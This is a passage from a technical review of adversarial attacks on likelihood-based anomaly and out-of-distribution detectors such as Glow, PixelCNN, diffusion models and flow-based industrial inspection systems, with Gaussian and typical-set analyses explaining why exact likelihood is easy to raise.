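For $t = 3.4$, the fraction in brackets is about 0.70, and the share is around $10^{-474}$. The fraction reaches 1 at $t = 8 - \log_2 17$, or about 3.91. An attack with this budget therefore cannot bring typical uniform noise below 3.91 bits per dimension, and the reported 4.2 is only 0.3 above that limit. For a flow, the limit applies to the score averaged over the noise added to the pixels.

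The lower bound falls as the budget grows. With 12 levels it drops to 3.36, and the counting argument no longer rules out a match with the average photograph.

A good fit to photographs also doesn't protect a model against scores like 4.2. Consider a coarse grid of images that uses only 16 of the possible levels for each value, spaced so that every image is within 8 levels of a grid image. Giving every grid image an NLL of 4.2 bits per dimension would use only $2^{-614}$ of the model's total probability. A model could do this and lose practically nothing on real photographs, so training to fit photographs does almost nothing to prevent such scores.

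### The opposite attack is stronger on paper

The table shows the average NLL, in bits per dimension, that Pope and colleagues report for real images under Glow after the lowering attack at each budget. The averages cover 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,200 bedroom images.

| Budget | Glow on CIFAR-10 | Glow on LSUN Bedroom |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered) | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 14 | 8.5 |
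| 4 | 320 | 15.2 |
| 8 | 2.0 million | 27.0 |
| 16 | – | 35.8 |
| 32 | – | 36.4 |

Changing a CIFAR-10 photograph by a single brightness level worsens its score by an average of 2.9 bits per dimension, or about 8,900 bits in total. The average score is then 6.3 bits per dimension, which is worse than that of the attacked noise. At a budget of 8, the average loss is roughly 300,000 times the 6.8 bits per dimension that the likelihood-raising attack gained on noise.

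That ratio is not very informative, because the figure of 2.0 million is unreliable. The frog photograph went from 1.6 to 150 under the same budget, so a minority of extreme images may account for most of the average, and the median could be far lower. Pope and colleagues also mention a highest observed value of $10^{16}$. One such image among 10,000 would have raised the average far above 2.0 million, so that value must come from a different run from the one in the table. They maintain that the trend is clear despite the instability. This seems right, since the scores at budgets of 1, 2 and 4 already rise steeply and varied little between evaluations.

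The explosion is also peculiar to the CIFAR-10 Glow. The bedroom Glow reaches 27.0 at the same budget and levels off near 36. RealNVP behaves similarly at a budget of 8, with the score depending on how long the attack runs:

| Model | Unaltered | 10 PGD steps | 20 PGD steps | 50 PGD steps | Random change instead of PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealNVP on CelebA | 2.9 | 14.3 | 17.9 | 24.9 | 5.8 |
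| RealNVP on LSUN Bedroom | 2.7 | 10.9 | 14.4 | 19.8 | 4.8 |

The scores were still climbing at 50 steps, so these numbers understate the worst case. The last column is a control, showing that even random changes of up to 8 levels make real images less likely, by 2.9 and 2.1 bits per dimension. Song and colleagues found the same effect with PixelCNN, where random changes pushed photographs outside the range of training scores even when the changes did little harm to a classifier's accuracy.

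#### Why the two directions differ

Part of the asymmetry comes from the scale. A digital image cannot have an NLL below zero, so an attack can reduce the NLL of noise that starts at 11 bits per dimension by at most 11. The counting argument lowers this limit to about 7.1 for typical noise at a budget of 8. An attack that lowers the likelihood has no such limit. In a flow, the base term falls with the square of the latent vector's length, and the attack can keep making the vector longer. If the whole 2.0 million came from the base term, the root mean square of the latent values would be about 1,700 standard deviations.

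The rest depends on where the attack starts. Pope and colleagues analyse the lowering attack exactly for a linear flow, which can only represent a Gaussian with some mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $K$. A change $\delta$ then alters the log-likelihood by

$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) = -(x-\mu)^{\top}K^{-1}\delta \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}K^{-1}\delta$$

Reversing $\delta$ flips the sign of the first term, but the second term is negative in every direction. So for any budget, the best lowering change has at least as large an effect as the best raising change. For random changes, the first term averages to zero and only the negative second term remains, which fits the result for RealNVP.

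Pope and colleagues show that if the Gaussian has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the change that lowers the likelihood most points directly away from the mean. At distance $r$ from the mean, a change of length $\epsilon$ in that direction lowers the log-likelihood by $(2\epsilon r + \epsilon^2)/(2\sigma^2)$ nats, while the same change towards the mean raises it by $(2\epsilon r - \epsilon^2)/(2\sigma^2)$. When $\epsilon$ is a tenth of $r$, the decrease is only about 10% larger than the increase.

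The asymmetry can be large only if there are directions in which the data vary very little. Pope and colleagues prove that, at the mean of the Gaussian, the most damaging change follows the direction of least variance. Suppose real images have a standard deviation of only 1 level in some direction, an attack can move an image up to 8 levels in that direction, and a real image starts 1 level from the centre. Moving it to the centre raises its log-likelihood by half a nat, while moving it 8 levels outwards lowers it by 40 nats. An outlier that starts 50 levels away in the same direction gains 368 nats by moving 8 levels inwards and loses 432 by moving 8 outwards, so the two attacks are nearly even. These are toy numbers and Glow is not Gaussian, but they show why the effects of a lowering attack on photographs and a raising attack on noise are poor guides to each other: a photograph starts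 near a peak in likelihood and has little to gain, while noise starts far from one and has much more to gain.

Once a change in likelihood crosses a filter's threshold, its size no longer matters. The filter rejects a photograph at 6.3 bits per dimension just as it rejects one at 2 million, and either rejection is a false alarm. The attack that raises likelihood makes the filter miss an outlier, and 6.8 bits per dimension were probably enough for that.

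### A PixelCNN detector falls from 99.7% to 0%

The main test on an autoregressive model used a different kind of input, adversarial examples, which are photographs with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong label. Song and colleagues proposed using PixelCNN to detect them. The changes tend to lower an image's likelihood, because an attacker who targets only the classifier has no reason to keep it high. Song and colleagues found this drop for every attack they tried at a budget of 8, including random changes.

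Uesato and colleagues first confirmed that a PixelCNN can detect adversarial examples. Their test images averaged 3.02 bits per dimension. With a threshold of 4.68, the model detected 99.7% of PGD adversarial examples with a budget of 8, at a false positive rate of 1%. When they added the negative log-likelihood to the attack's objective, the model detected 0% at the same threshold.

The attacked images received a higher likelihood than the unaltered photographs they came from. The attack did not require this. The average photograph starts about 5,100 bits on the safe side of the threshold, so an attacker could have lowered its likelihood by up to that much to fool the classifier. Instead, the search found changes that improved both objectives. Uesato and colleagues show this with histograms and give no average gain, so the size of the improvement cannot be compared with the 20,900 bits for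 Glow.

The result also counts against the argument by Song and colleagues that fooling a generative model and a classifier together should be hard. They reasoned that because the two are trained separately with their own parameters, a direction that raises the likelihood should rarely also cause a wrong label. But in a space of 3,072 values, the direction that raises the likelihood doesn't have to match the one that causes a wrong label. A search can use part of each step for each goal, as long as the two directions don't strongly oppose each other. The detection rate of 0% suggests that the opposition was weak, at least for this pair of networks.

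Song and colleagues had already produced some evidence that the likelihood of an attacked image is easy to restore. After PixelDefend had cleaned attacked photographs within a budget of 16, the detector was much less able to identify them. Images from two of the subtler classifier attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, became barely distinguishable from ordinary test images. Images from the cruder fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step, also improved but remained less likely than clean photographs. PixelDefend's search is greedy, so a better one might have closed that gap. Song and colleagues conclude that PixelCNN is "only sensitive in one direction", meaning that it readily detects changes that lower an image's probability but hardly detects those that raise it.

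All these PixelCNN experiments start from real photographs, and a photograph with changes of 8 or 16 levels usually still shows the same thing, so a high likelihood is arguably correct. The detector fails to detect the tampering, but it has not accepted anything foreign to its training data.

Noise would need a much larger increase in likelihood. Uniform noise averages at least 8 bits per dimension under any model, so a typical noise image would have to fall by at least 3.3 bits per dimension, or about 10,200 bits in total, to reach the threshold of 4.68. This is possible under the counting argument, since its floor of 3.91 is below the threshold. But Uesato and colleagues did not try starting from noise, and their 0% result does not show what would happen if they had. Yoon and colleagues started from outlier images under PixelCNN++, but without gradients and with a budget of only about 2.5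 levels.

### Flow-based detectors in industrial inspection

Flows are used in factories to flag defects in camera images, in detectors such as CFlow and FastFlow, after learning what intact products look like. A network trained beforehand on other images first turns the picture into features, which are numbers describing textures and shapes. A flow then estimates the density of those features for intact products. This density is exact for the features, but it is not the likelihood of the image.

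Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, attacked both detectors with PGD, computing gradients through the flow and the feature network back to the pixels. They used images of 256 by 256 pixels and a budget of 2 brightness levels, a quarter of what Pope and colleagues allowed. The attack lowers the anomaly scores of defective products and raises those of intact ones. The table gives the average AUROC over the product categories in three collections of factory images.

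| Collection | CFlow, unaltered | CFlow, attacked | FastFlow, unaltered | FastFlow, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD (15 categories) | 0.960 | 0 | 0.985 | 0.023 |
| VisA (12 categories) | 0.874 | 0 | 0.895 | 0.002 |
| BTAD (3 categories) | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.928 | 0.117 |

Unlike the PixelCNN tests, this test starts with real outliers. A scratched or leaking part is still defective after its pixels change by 2 levels, so the correct label is clear. The collapse is also consistent across categories. The best result for either flow under attack is 0.224, from FastFlow on the second BTAD product.

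But Cao and colleagues altered the intact products as well as the defective ones, so an AUROC of zero means only that every attacked defect scored as less unusual than every attacked intact part. It doesn't measure how many defects would pass a threshold set on unaltered images. Pope and colleagues' results show why this matters. If a detector gives real images a score of 2.4 and outliers a score of 6, an attack that only pushed the real images up to 27 would produce an AUROC of zero, while every outlier remained as easy to reject as before. Someone who wants to get a faulty part through inspection usually controls only the image of that part. A fairer test would alter only the defects and report the detection rate at a fixed threshold, as Uesato and colleagues did.

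Cao and colleagues also tried an attack that limits the square root of the summed squared changes to 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the first budget suggests, and the change is spread evenly, this amounts to about a tenth of a brightness level per value. The effects were less uniform. On pictures of bottles, CFlow's AUROC fell from 1.000 to 0.485 and FastFlow's from 1.000 to 0.022, and on metal grids both fell to zero. Saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would mostly erase changes this small, but not those made by the attack with 2 levels.

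The flow is probably not the weak part. Three detectors without flows did just as badly on MVTec AD under the same 2-level attack. SPADE, which compares features with stored examples, fell from 0.854 to 0, CFA from 0.992 to 0.002, and OCR-GAN, which reconstructs the image and looks for differences, from 0.878 to 0. In *PatchGuard*, Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) attribute the weakness of several other feature-based detectors partly to highly vulnerable feature networks. CFlow and FastFlow rely on such networks too. An attacker may be able to make a defect's features look like those of an intact part, in which case even a perfect density estimate for the features would accept the defect. Separating the flow's weakness from the feature network's would require attacking the features directly and measuring how much the flow's density can rise by itself.

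Newer tests have moved away from flows. Nafez and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of PGD with a budget of 8 levels against the ten existing detectors in their main comparison, none of which uses a flow. After the attack, all ten had an AUROC below 0.14 on MVTec AD. This attack, too, alters both normal and anomalous images, so the same caution applies to these numbers.

Since 2024, no one appears to have published a likelihood-raising attack on the transformer-based flows that have revived the field. STARFlow would be an interesting target because its density, like FastFlow's, applies to the output of another network. An attack on the input pixels would have to pass through the autoencoder's encoder, so a high density for the resulting code could come from a weakness in either the encoder or the flow.

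## Large and unrestricted changes: which images the search finds

An attack that can change each pixel by only a few brightness levels can add a faint pattern to a picture but cannot change what it looks like. When larger changes are allowed, the resulting images show which inputs a model assigns high likelihood. In the experiments so far, the search has mostly moved towards blurred images with few colours.

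### Recoloured, shifted and generated outliers

Yoon and colleagues trained Glow and PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and searched among altered versions of SVHN house numbers and CelebA faces in three ways. The colour search could multiply brightness and contrast by 0.5 to 1.5 and saturation by 0 to 2, and could shift the hue freely. The affine search combined rotation, shifts, shear and rescaling. The third search used a generator network, StyleGAN2, trained on each collection of outliers.

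The colour and affine searches each altered 5,000 outliers, and the third search generated 5,000 images. The table gives the AUROC against 10,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 test photographs. Unlike the numbers from the industrial inspection tests, these reflect only what happened to the outliers.

| Outliers and model | Unaltered | Pixel ball, 2.55 levels | Affine | Colour | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
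| House numbers, Glow | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| House numbers, PixelCNN++ | 0.076 | 0.078 | 0.015 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Faces, Glow | 0.542 | 0.547 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.036 |
| Faces, PixelCNN++ | 0.639 | 0.644 | 0.085 | 0.003 | 0.053 |

The rows for faces are more informative because both models already rank house numbers above CIFAR-10 photographs. Glow gives a random face a lower likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 photograph in 54% of pairs before the colour search and in about 0.1% after it.

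An AUROC this low also limits how well any threshold can work. If a threshold rejects 5% of real photographs, every face it rejects is less likely than at least 95% of them, and even a few such faces would push the AUROC above 0.001. Such a threshold can therefore reject at most about 0.2% of the recoloured faces under Glow and 0.4% under PixelCNN++. But the detector was poor at detecting unaltered faces even before the colour search made it useless.

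Four colour settings can do this much because they control a lot of the image's detail. Halving both brightness and contrast cuts the differences between neighbouring pixels to a quarter, and zero saturation makes the three colour channels identical. The affine changes can also remove detail. Shifting a 32 by 32 picture by 10 pixels both horizontally and vertically moves more than half of it out of the frame, and the image library that Yoon and colleagues used fills the gap with black by default. They describe the worst cases as very blurry, with large areas of a single colour.

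The generated faces score somewhat lower than the recoloured ones, probably because the generator mostly produces realistic pictures. But only 24 of the 10,000 test photographs had a higher likelihood than the best generated face under Glow, and only 28 did under PixelCNN++. For the best unaltered face, the counts were 177 and 391. The search sometimes pushed the generator into producing something like noise instead of a face. Yoon and colleagues kept these images because they were outliers too.

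Recolouring works better against some kinds of detector than others. One classifier, trained to give uncertain predictions on a separate set of outliers, fell only from 0.992 to 0.916 on recoloured faces. Another detector, which measures distances between a classifier's internal features, fell from 0.796 to 0.064.

#### The pixel search that found nothing

The AUROCs in the pixel-ball column are slightly higher than those for unaltered images. But the ball around an image contains the image itself, so the most likely image in the ball must be at least as likely as the original. Either the search ended at less likely images than it started from, or the two columns used slightly different outliers. In both cases, the result is weak evidence about how far a change of 2.55 levels can raise the likelihood.

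The same search, which used no gradients, lowered the AUROC of SSD, a detector that compares learned features, from 0.989 to 0.199 on house numbers. It is unclear why it failed on both likelihood models. Its 20,000 steps may have been too few, since they would visit each of the 3,072 pixel values only about six or seven times if each step changed one value. The gradient attack that Pope and colleagues ran on Glow made large gains with a budget of 8, so the search's failure is poor evidence that small changes are harmless.

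### Six searches on a continuous flow

Arvinte and colleagues did use gradients, and in one search they allowed the whole pixel range, but their model was a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. Such a model learns to remove noise in small steps. The same network also defines a differential equation that carries an image $x_0$ smoothly to a vector $x_1$ with a nearly Gaussian distribution, so the model can act as a continuous flow:

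$$\log p(x_0) = \log p_1(x_1) + \int_0^1 \nabla \cdot f(x_t, t)\, dt$$

Here $f$ is the velocity at which the image moves, and $\nabla \cdot f$, its divergence, is the rate at which a tiny volume around the image expands. The integral takes the place of the log-determinant. Computing the divergence exactly would take thousands of evaluations at every moment, so Arvinte and colleagues estimated it with random vectors of $+1$ and $-1$, which means their likelihood scores are also estimates.

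The table shows one example from each search. Arvinte and colleagues report log-densities per dimension for pixel values between −1 and 1. The conversion to bits per dimension assumes they used natural logarithms, which is consistent with their scores for random noise. The last column gives each image's PNG file size in bytes per pixel value, their measure of complexity.

| Search | Log-density | Bits per dimension (approx.) | PNG size |
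|---|---|---|---|
| None (test photograph) | 2.33 | 3.6 | 0.80 |
| Near a photograph | 3.49 | 2.0 | 0.78 |
| Near a photograph, with a reward for fine detail | 2.18 | 3.9 | 0.88 |
| Near random noise | 1.27 | 5.2 | 0.83 |
| Near random noise, base term only | 0.92 | 5.7 | 0.86 |
| Whole pixel range | 3.72 | 1.6 | 0.60 |
| Latent vector | 6.69 | −2.7 | 0.40 |

The score in the last row can be negative because it describes the density at a single point.

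#### Unrestricted ascent

The search over the whole pixel range started from uniform mid-grey and ended in nearly monochrome images with faint shapes. These had higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 test photographs. Arvinte and colleagues infer that the density has a strong peak around mid-grey, but the result is weak evidence because the search started there.

The search also did not find the most likely images. Arvinte and colleagues scored seven one-colour images without optimization and got log-densities between 4.63 and 7.55, well above the 3.72 in the table. Smooth, blurred patterns on a black background scored between 6.61 and 7.46. The unrestricted search levelled off without fully converging, so its results are a lower bound on how likely a simple image can be.

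#### Ascent near a photograph and in latent space

When the search had to stay within about 8 levels of a photograph, it made the picture smoother. In the example, this improved the score by about 1.7 bits per dimension, or 5,100 bits over the whole image.

The search in latent space improved the score the most, by about 6.3 bits per dimension when it started from the photograph in the table. The base term can account for only about 0.17 of that, so nearly all of the gain must have come from the volume term. The fast solver used during this search underestimated the final log-density, giving 4.67 where the accurate solver gave 6.69. In the unrestricted search, the fast solver overestimated it.

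The latent search produced very smooth, nearly monochrome patterns, some of which kept part of the original structure. One image of a vehicle turned into the silhouette of a cat. Arvinte and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has learned something meaningful, since attacks on robust classifiers also tend to produce recognizable shapes. Cats are a CIFAR-10 class, so a high likelihood for a cat-like picture could be partly correct, but most of the results look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs.

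#### The search for complex, likely images

Serrà and colleagues had found that simpler images tend to get higher likelihoods, but they had not used an attack to look for exceptions. Arvinte and colleagues did, by adding a reward for high-frequency detail to the objective. They tried four weights for the reward on the same photograph:

| Weight of the reward | Log-density | Bits per dimension (approx.) | PNG size |
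|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.10 | 2.5 | 0.794 |
| 0.3 | 2.49 | 3.4 | 0.837 |
| 1 | 2.64 | 3.2 | 0.853 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 4.2 | 0.857 |

Likelihood generally fell as detail increased, although the trend is not perfectly regular. None of the six searches, run on a set of 20 samples, found an image that was both complex and highly likely. The paper concludes that the density is robust against such attacks.

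The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because a search of 20 samples can easily miss rare images and the attack near random noise was unstable. The sample was probably small because one pass of the solver took about 34 seconds and 48 GB of memory. At that speed, 500 steps would take nearly five hours.

#### Cartoons and blur in other diffusion models

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, used a different method and found a similar bias in diffusion models of larger images. They started from a partly noisy image and removed the remaining noise without the random steps of normal sampling, which leads to images of much higher density. Starting from heavy noise gave blank images, and light noise gave blurry ones. Moderate noise gave cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons. On CIFAR-10, none of the 512 ordinary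 samples they drew at each noise level had a higher likelihood than the high-density image. Blurring a photograph of a face always raised its likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. They also report a 97% correlation between an image's likelihood and the amount of information in it, measured by PNG size. But the 1,344 images in that test ranged from sharp to extremely blurred, so the correlation among ordinary photographs could be much weaker.

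### Noise under Glow and noise under the diffusion model

Arvinte and colleagues found that ascent near random noise never reached a higher likelihood than the average real image. This is consistent with Pope and colleagues' attack on Glow, where the attacked noise scored 4.2 bits per dimension against 3.4 for test images (lower means more likely). Pope and colleagues counted a likelihood within the range of real images as success, while Arvinte and colleagues looked for one above the average.

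The noise in the diffusion example ended at about 5.2 bits per dimension, roughly 1.5 worse than the photograph in the same figure. The noise under Glow came closer, within 0.8 of the average photograph.

| | Glow | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | Uniform from 0 to 255 | Gaussian around mid-grey |
| Budget | 8 levels | About 20 levels |
| Method | PGD, 100 steps | Adam, up to 500 steps |
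| Example after the attack | 4.2 bits per dimension | About 5.2 bits per dimension |

The budget and the starting noise should both have made the attack on the diffusion model easier. The counting argument that put the floor for Glow at 3.91 bits per dimension gives a much lower floor here. Arvinte and colleagues describe their noise as $\mathcal{N}(0, 0.2)$, which puts the floor at about 1.4 bits per dimension if 0.2 is the standard deviation and about 2.5 if it is the variance. In either case, the counting argument doesn't rule out noise that scores better than a typical photograph.

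The remaining possible explanations are the model and the optimization. Before the attack, Glow assigned Pope and colleagues' noise 11 bits per dimension, 3 more than uniform noise would need under a model that gives every brightness level equal probability. The diffusion model penalized noise much less, assigning about 8.6 bits per dimension to the strongest uniform noise that Arvinte and colleagues tried. Part of the gain on Glow therefore came from removing an unusually large penalty.

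The optimization may also have failed, since attacking the base term alone did about as well overall, although it ended slightly lower in the table's example. When optimizing a simplified objective works as well as optimizing the real one, the search on the real one has probably missed better images. Distinguishing a robust model from a weak search would require running the same attack on Glow and the diffusion model, with the same noise and budget.

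The Glow result also makes it doubtful that the trade-off between complexity and likelihood holds for flows in general. The attack changed no value in the noise image by more than 8 levels, so PNG could hardly have compressed the resulting image much. Yet Glow gave this complex image a likelihood within the range of real photographs, though not an exceptionally high one.

### Likelihood ascent as a tool

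The same ascent can be useful when it starts from a reasonable point and stops early. Li, Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues (2025), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Models for Bi-manual Visuomotor Policy*, used it to control two-armed robots. Their flow assigns likelihoods to sequences of robot actions, given camera input, rather than to images. The system draws a sequence from the flow and then refines it with ten Adam steps that raise its exact log-likelihood.

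On a simulated task in which the robot hits a block with a hammer, this refinement raised the success rate from 37% to 51%. Each rate comes from 100 trials, so the difference is about two standard errors. Across 50 simulated tasks, the refined flow succeeded in 38.06% of trials on average, compared with 28.04% for a diffusion-based policy. That comparison combines the effects of the flow and the refinement.

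The gain may not have required gradients. In the hammer task, drawing 128 sequences and keeping the most likely one gave 50%, about the same as refinement. Selection took under 20 milliseconds and refinement took 455. Refinement did much better on some tasks, such as lifting a pot, where it reached 80% against 59% for selection, but selection sometimes did better on the hardest tasks. Selection is also safer in one respect, because it can only return a sequence that the flow has sampled, whereas ascent could in principle leave the region of sensible actions. Li and colleagues used selection for their tests on real robots.

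They also varied how widely the system samples latent vectors. Halving the standard deviation of the base distribution gave the 51% above, while the full standard deviation gave 41% and a quarter of it gave 42%. The drop from half to a quarter suggests that sampling too close to the centre of the distribution can hurt, although chance could explain differences of this size.

#### Restoring damaged images

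Image restoration keeps the ascent under control with a second objective. Given a damaged picture $y$, the aim is to find a clean picture $x$ that explains the damage and is also plausible by itself:

$$\max_x\ \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

The first term measures how well $x$ accounts for the damaged picture, and the second is the likelihood under the generative model. *Deep Unfolding with Normalizing Flow Priors for Inverse Problems* (2021) explains that the second term is necessary because many implausible pictures can fit the damaged one equally well. Without the first term, this would be the same problem as the unrestricted attack. If the first term has too little weight, the result will probably drift towards the smooth images that such an attack finds.

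*Blind Image Restoration with Flow Based Priors* (2020) uses a flow's exact likelihood for the second term and runs Adam on the latent vector instead of the pixels, working from coarse to fine. The search is the same kind as the latent attack, except that it also ties the result to the damaged picture. *Deep Unfolding with Normalizing Flow Priors for Inverse Problems* turns the optimization steps into network layers and trains them, so that restoration is faster and more accurate.

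#### Sampling with added noise

The method that Jayaram and Thickstun used to generate images with PixelCNN++, Langevin dynamics, adds random noise $\varepsilon_t$ to each gradient step:

$$x^{(t+1)} = x^{(t)} + \eta\,\nabla_x \log p_\sigma(x^{(t)}) + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\varepsilon_t$$

Here $p_\sigma$ is the smoothed version of the model and $\eta$ is the step size. On a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, plain ascent ends at the centre, while Langevin dynamics stays at a distance of about 55, where nearly all samples lie. Search without the random term can go wrong, as in Arvinte and colleagues' unrestricted search, where plain ascent led to almost monochrome images.

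Jayaram and Thickstun rounded 1,000 generated images to 8 bits and scored them with the original model. With more steps, the median likelihood approached that of real test images. An attacker could use the same procedure to aim for an ordinary likelihood, but the result should look like a sample from the model and may no longer be an outlier. The method is also slow. Accurate CIFAR-10 samples took 200,000 passes through the network (10,000 steps at each of 20 noise levels), compared with 3,072 passes to generate the values one by one. Stopping early leaves the image noisy.

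The same procedure can fill in missing parts of a picture, increase its resolution or separate two overlapping pictures. Jayaram and Thickstun tested separation on random pairs of CIFAR-10 pictures and measured the results by FID, which compares the statistics of two image collections and is lower for a closer match. The exact-likelihood models PixelCNN++ and Glow scored 37.89 and 37.09, both worse than the 28.02 of a baseline labelled "Average", which presumably returns the blended picture. A model trained to estimate the gradient of the log-density directly scored 22.12.

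## Why exact likelihood is easy to raise

A small change to an image can greatly raise its likelihood if the model penalizes changes in some directions much more heavily than in others. A Gaussian model shows this in closed form.

### The best step under a Gaussian

Describe an image by its deviations $r_i$ from the mean along the principal directions, the perpendicular axes along which the data vary independently, and let $v_i$ be the variance of the data along each axis. The log-likelihood is a constant minus a penalty:

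$$\log p = C - \frac12\sum_i \frac{r_i^2}{v_i}$$

The attacker adds a change $d_i$ along each axis, with total length at most $L$. To find the best change, one minimizes the new penalty plus a multiplier $k \ge 0$ that enforces the limit:

$$\frac12\sum_i \frac{(r_i+d_i)^2}{v_i} + \frac{k}{2}\Big(\sum_i d_i^2 - L^2\Big)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $(r_i+d_i)/v_i + k d_i = 0$, and therefore

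$$d_i = -\frac{r_i}{1+k v_i}$$

The budget $L$ determines $k$. If $L$ is large enough to reach the mean, $k$ is zero and the step goes straight there. With a smaller budget, the step removes almost all of the deviation along axes where $v_i$ is far below $1/k$, and very little of it along axes where $v_i$ is far above $1/k$.

Pope and colleagues derived the opposite step, which lowers the likelihood most. In the same notation it is $-r_i/(1-2\eta v_i)$, with $2\eta v_i \ge 1$ for every axis. This is the same formula with the sign of the multiplier reversed, so the step points away from the mean.

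Suppose two axes have variances 1 and 0.0001, and an outlier deviates from the mean by 1 along the first and 0.1 along the second. Its penalty is $\tfrac12(1 + 100) = 50.5$ nats. A step of length 0.1 along the second axis, about a tenth of the distance to the mean, removes 50 nats, or 99% of the penalty. The optimal step of the same length, with $k \approx 79$, removes only about 0.01 nats more. A step of that length along the first axis removes less than 0.1 nats.

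Directions with little variance also make a density model good at spotting outliers. Real images hardly vary along these directions, so an outlier will almost certainly deviate along them and receive a much lower likelihood. The attacker has to undo only these deviations, which may be small.

### How much of the penalty on noise can go

With a budget of 8 levels per value, a change to a 32 by 32 colour image has a total length of at most $8\sqrt{3072} \approx 443$ levels. Uniform noise typically deviates by about 74 levels along every axis, because its values are independent and equally spread. Cancelling the deviation along $m$ axes takes a change of length $74\sqrt{m}$, so a change within the budget can cancel it along at most about 36 of the 3,072 axes.

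Partial cancellation is more efficient than this suggests, because the penalty grows with the square of the deviation. The table assumes that the whole penalty comes equally from $m$ axes.

| Axes that carry the penalty | Deviation cancelled along each | Penalty removed |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 100% | 100% |
| 110 | 57% | 82% |
| 400 | 30% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 19% | 34% |
| 3,072 | 11% | 20% |

These are upper limits, since the limit on each pixel value is stricter than the limit on total length.

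Pope and colleagues' noise image fell from 11 to 4.2 bits per dimension, while the average photograph scored 3.4. In a Gaussian with the same scores, the penalty would be 0.72 bits per dimension for the average photograph and about 8.3 for the noise image. The drop of 6.8 would remove 82% of the noise image's penalty, which is possible only if roughly 110 axes or fewer, under 4% of the total, account for nearly all of it.

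The limit on the length of the change still applies to Glow, but the table does not, because Glow is not Gaussian. Its sensitive directions differ from image to image, and the penalty can change as the attack alters the image. If a Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10 spread its penalty on noise over a thousand axes or more, the same attack would raise the likelihood much less than it did on Glow. Fitting such a Gaussian takes little compute, and it may also be a respectable outlier detector. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, a 2019 study of the same failures, found a full-covariance Gaussian highly competitive with modern generative models.

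### What each term of a flow can contribute

Close to any one image, a flow behaves like a linear map, the Jacobian $J$. Its singular values $\sigma_i$ are the factors by which it stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. As Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, write it, the log-determinant term is the sum of their logarithms:

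$$\log|\det J| = \sum_i \log \sigma_i$$

A large $\sigma_i$ corresponds to a small variance, $v_i = 1/\sigma_i^2$. Strong stretching raises the log-determinant and also makes the base term steep in that direction, because a small change in the pixels moves the latent vector a long way. In a linear flow, $J$ is the same everywhere, so an attack can only change the base term, whereas in Glow both terms vary.

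The base term is bounded above. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is densest at the origin, but nearly all of its samples lie close to a shell of radius $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$. Moving from the shell to the origin raises the log-density by $3072/2 = 1536$ nats, or only 0.72 bits per dimension. If the latents of real images lie on the shell, an outlier's base term can exceed theirs by at most this amount, and any larger likelihood advantage must come from the log-determinant.

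Choi and colleagues found that their Glow models mapped CIFAR-10 photographs, house numbers and faces to shells with mean radii between 42 and 54, all below the expected 55.4. The base term lowers an image's log-likelihood by 0.41 bits per dimension at radius 42 and by 0.68 at radius 54, so it can explain an average difference of at most about 0.27 between any two of these collections. Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow gave house numbers an average log-likelihood 1.08 bits per dimension higher than photographs. If the two sets of models are alike, at least three quarters of that difference comes from the log-determinant.

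Choi and colleagues find it disturbing that the latent vectors of the photographs themselves lie off the shell, and suggest that training forces them towards the centre. But training also rewards stretching, which pushes the vectors outwards. If a flow could rescale all its latent vectors by a common factor, the likelihood of the training images would be highest when their average squared radius was exactly 3,072. A flow that puts its training images at radius 50 would gain only about 30 nats per image, or 0.014 bits per dimension, from this rescaling. So the vectors may lie off the shell just because moving them onto it would barely raise the likelihood.

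The ceiling of 0.72 applies to images that start on the shell, and noise probably starts well outside it. If the base term explained the entire gap of 7.6 bits per dimension between Pope and colleagues' noise and the average photograph, the noise would have a latent radius of about 188. This is consistent with Choi and colleagues' data, in which the latent vector's distance from the shell perfectly separated noise from photographs. An attack on noise can therefore gain a lot from the base term, but an attack that tries to outscore real photographs by a wide margin has to raise the log-determinant.

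Removing the log-determinant's influence would limit how high the likelihood can go. Additive coupling layers shift values without rescaling them, so they leave volumes unchanged. Behrmann and colleagues trained an additive flow on CIFAR-10 that reached 3.55 bits per dimension on test images, against 3.51 for a flow with rescaling. If every other layer stretches space equally for all images and the base distribution is a fixed standard Gaussian, no image can score much below $3.55 - 0.72 = 2.83$ bits per dimension under such a model. That would rule out the extreme scores of smooth images, but not a score of 4.2 for noise.

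### The typical set

The contrast between the origin and the shell illustrates a general fact, that the most likely outcome of a distribution need not resemble its usual outcomes. If a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is tossed 3,072 times, the single most likely sequence is all heads, with a negative log-likelihood of 0.74 bits per toss. But nearly every sequence that occurs in practice has about 1,843 heads and a negative log-likelihood of about 0.97 bits per toss. This example involves no volumes or coordinates, so the same thing can happen in an autoregressive model.

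Information theory calls the usual outcomes the typical set. For $N$ independent draws from a distribution with entropy $H$, it contains the sequences that satisfy

$$\Big|-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n) - H\Big| \le \delta$$

for some small $\delta$. With long sequences, the set holds almost all of the probability even though it contains only a small fraction of the possible sequences. Applied to a single image, the rule accepts an NLL close to the average and rejects one that is too high or too low.

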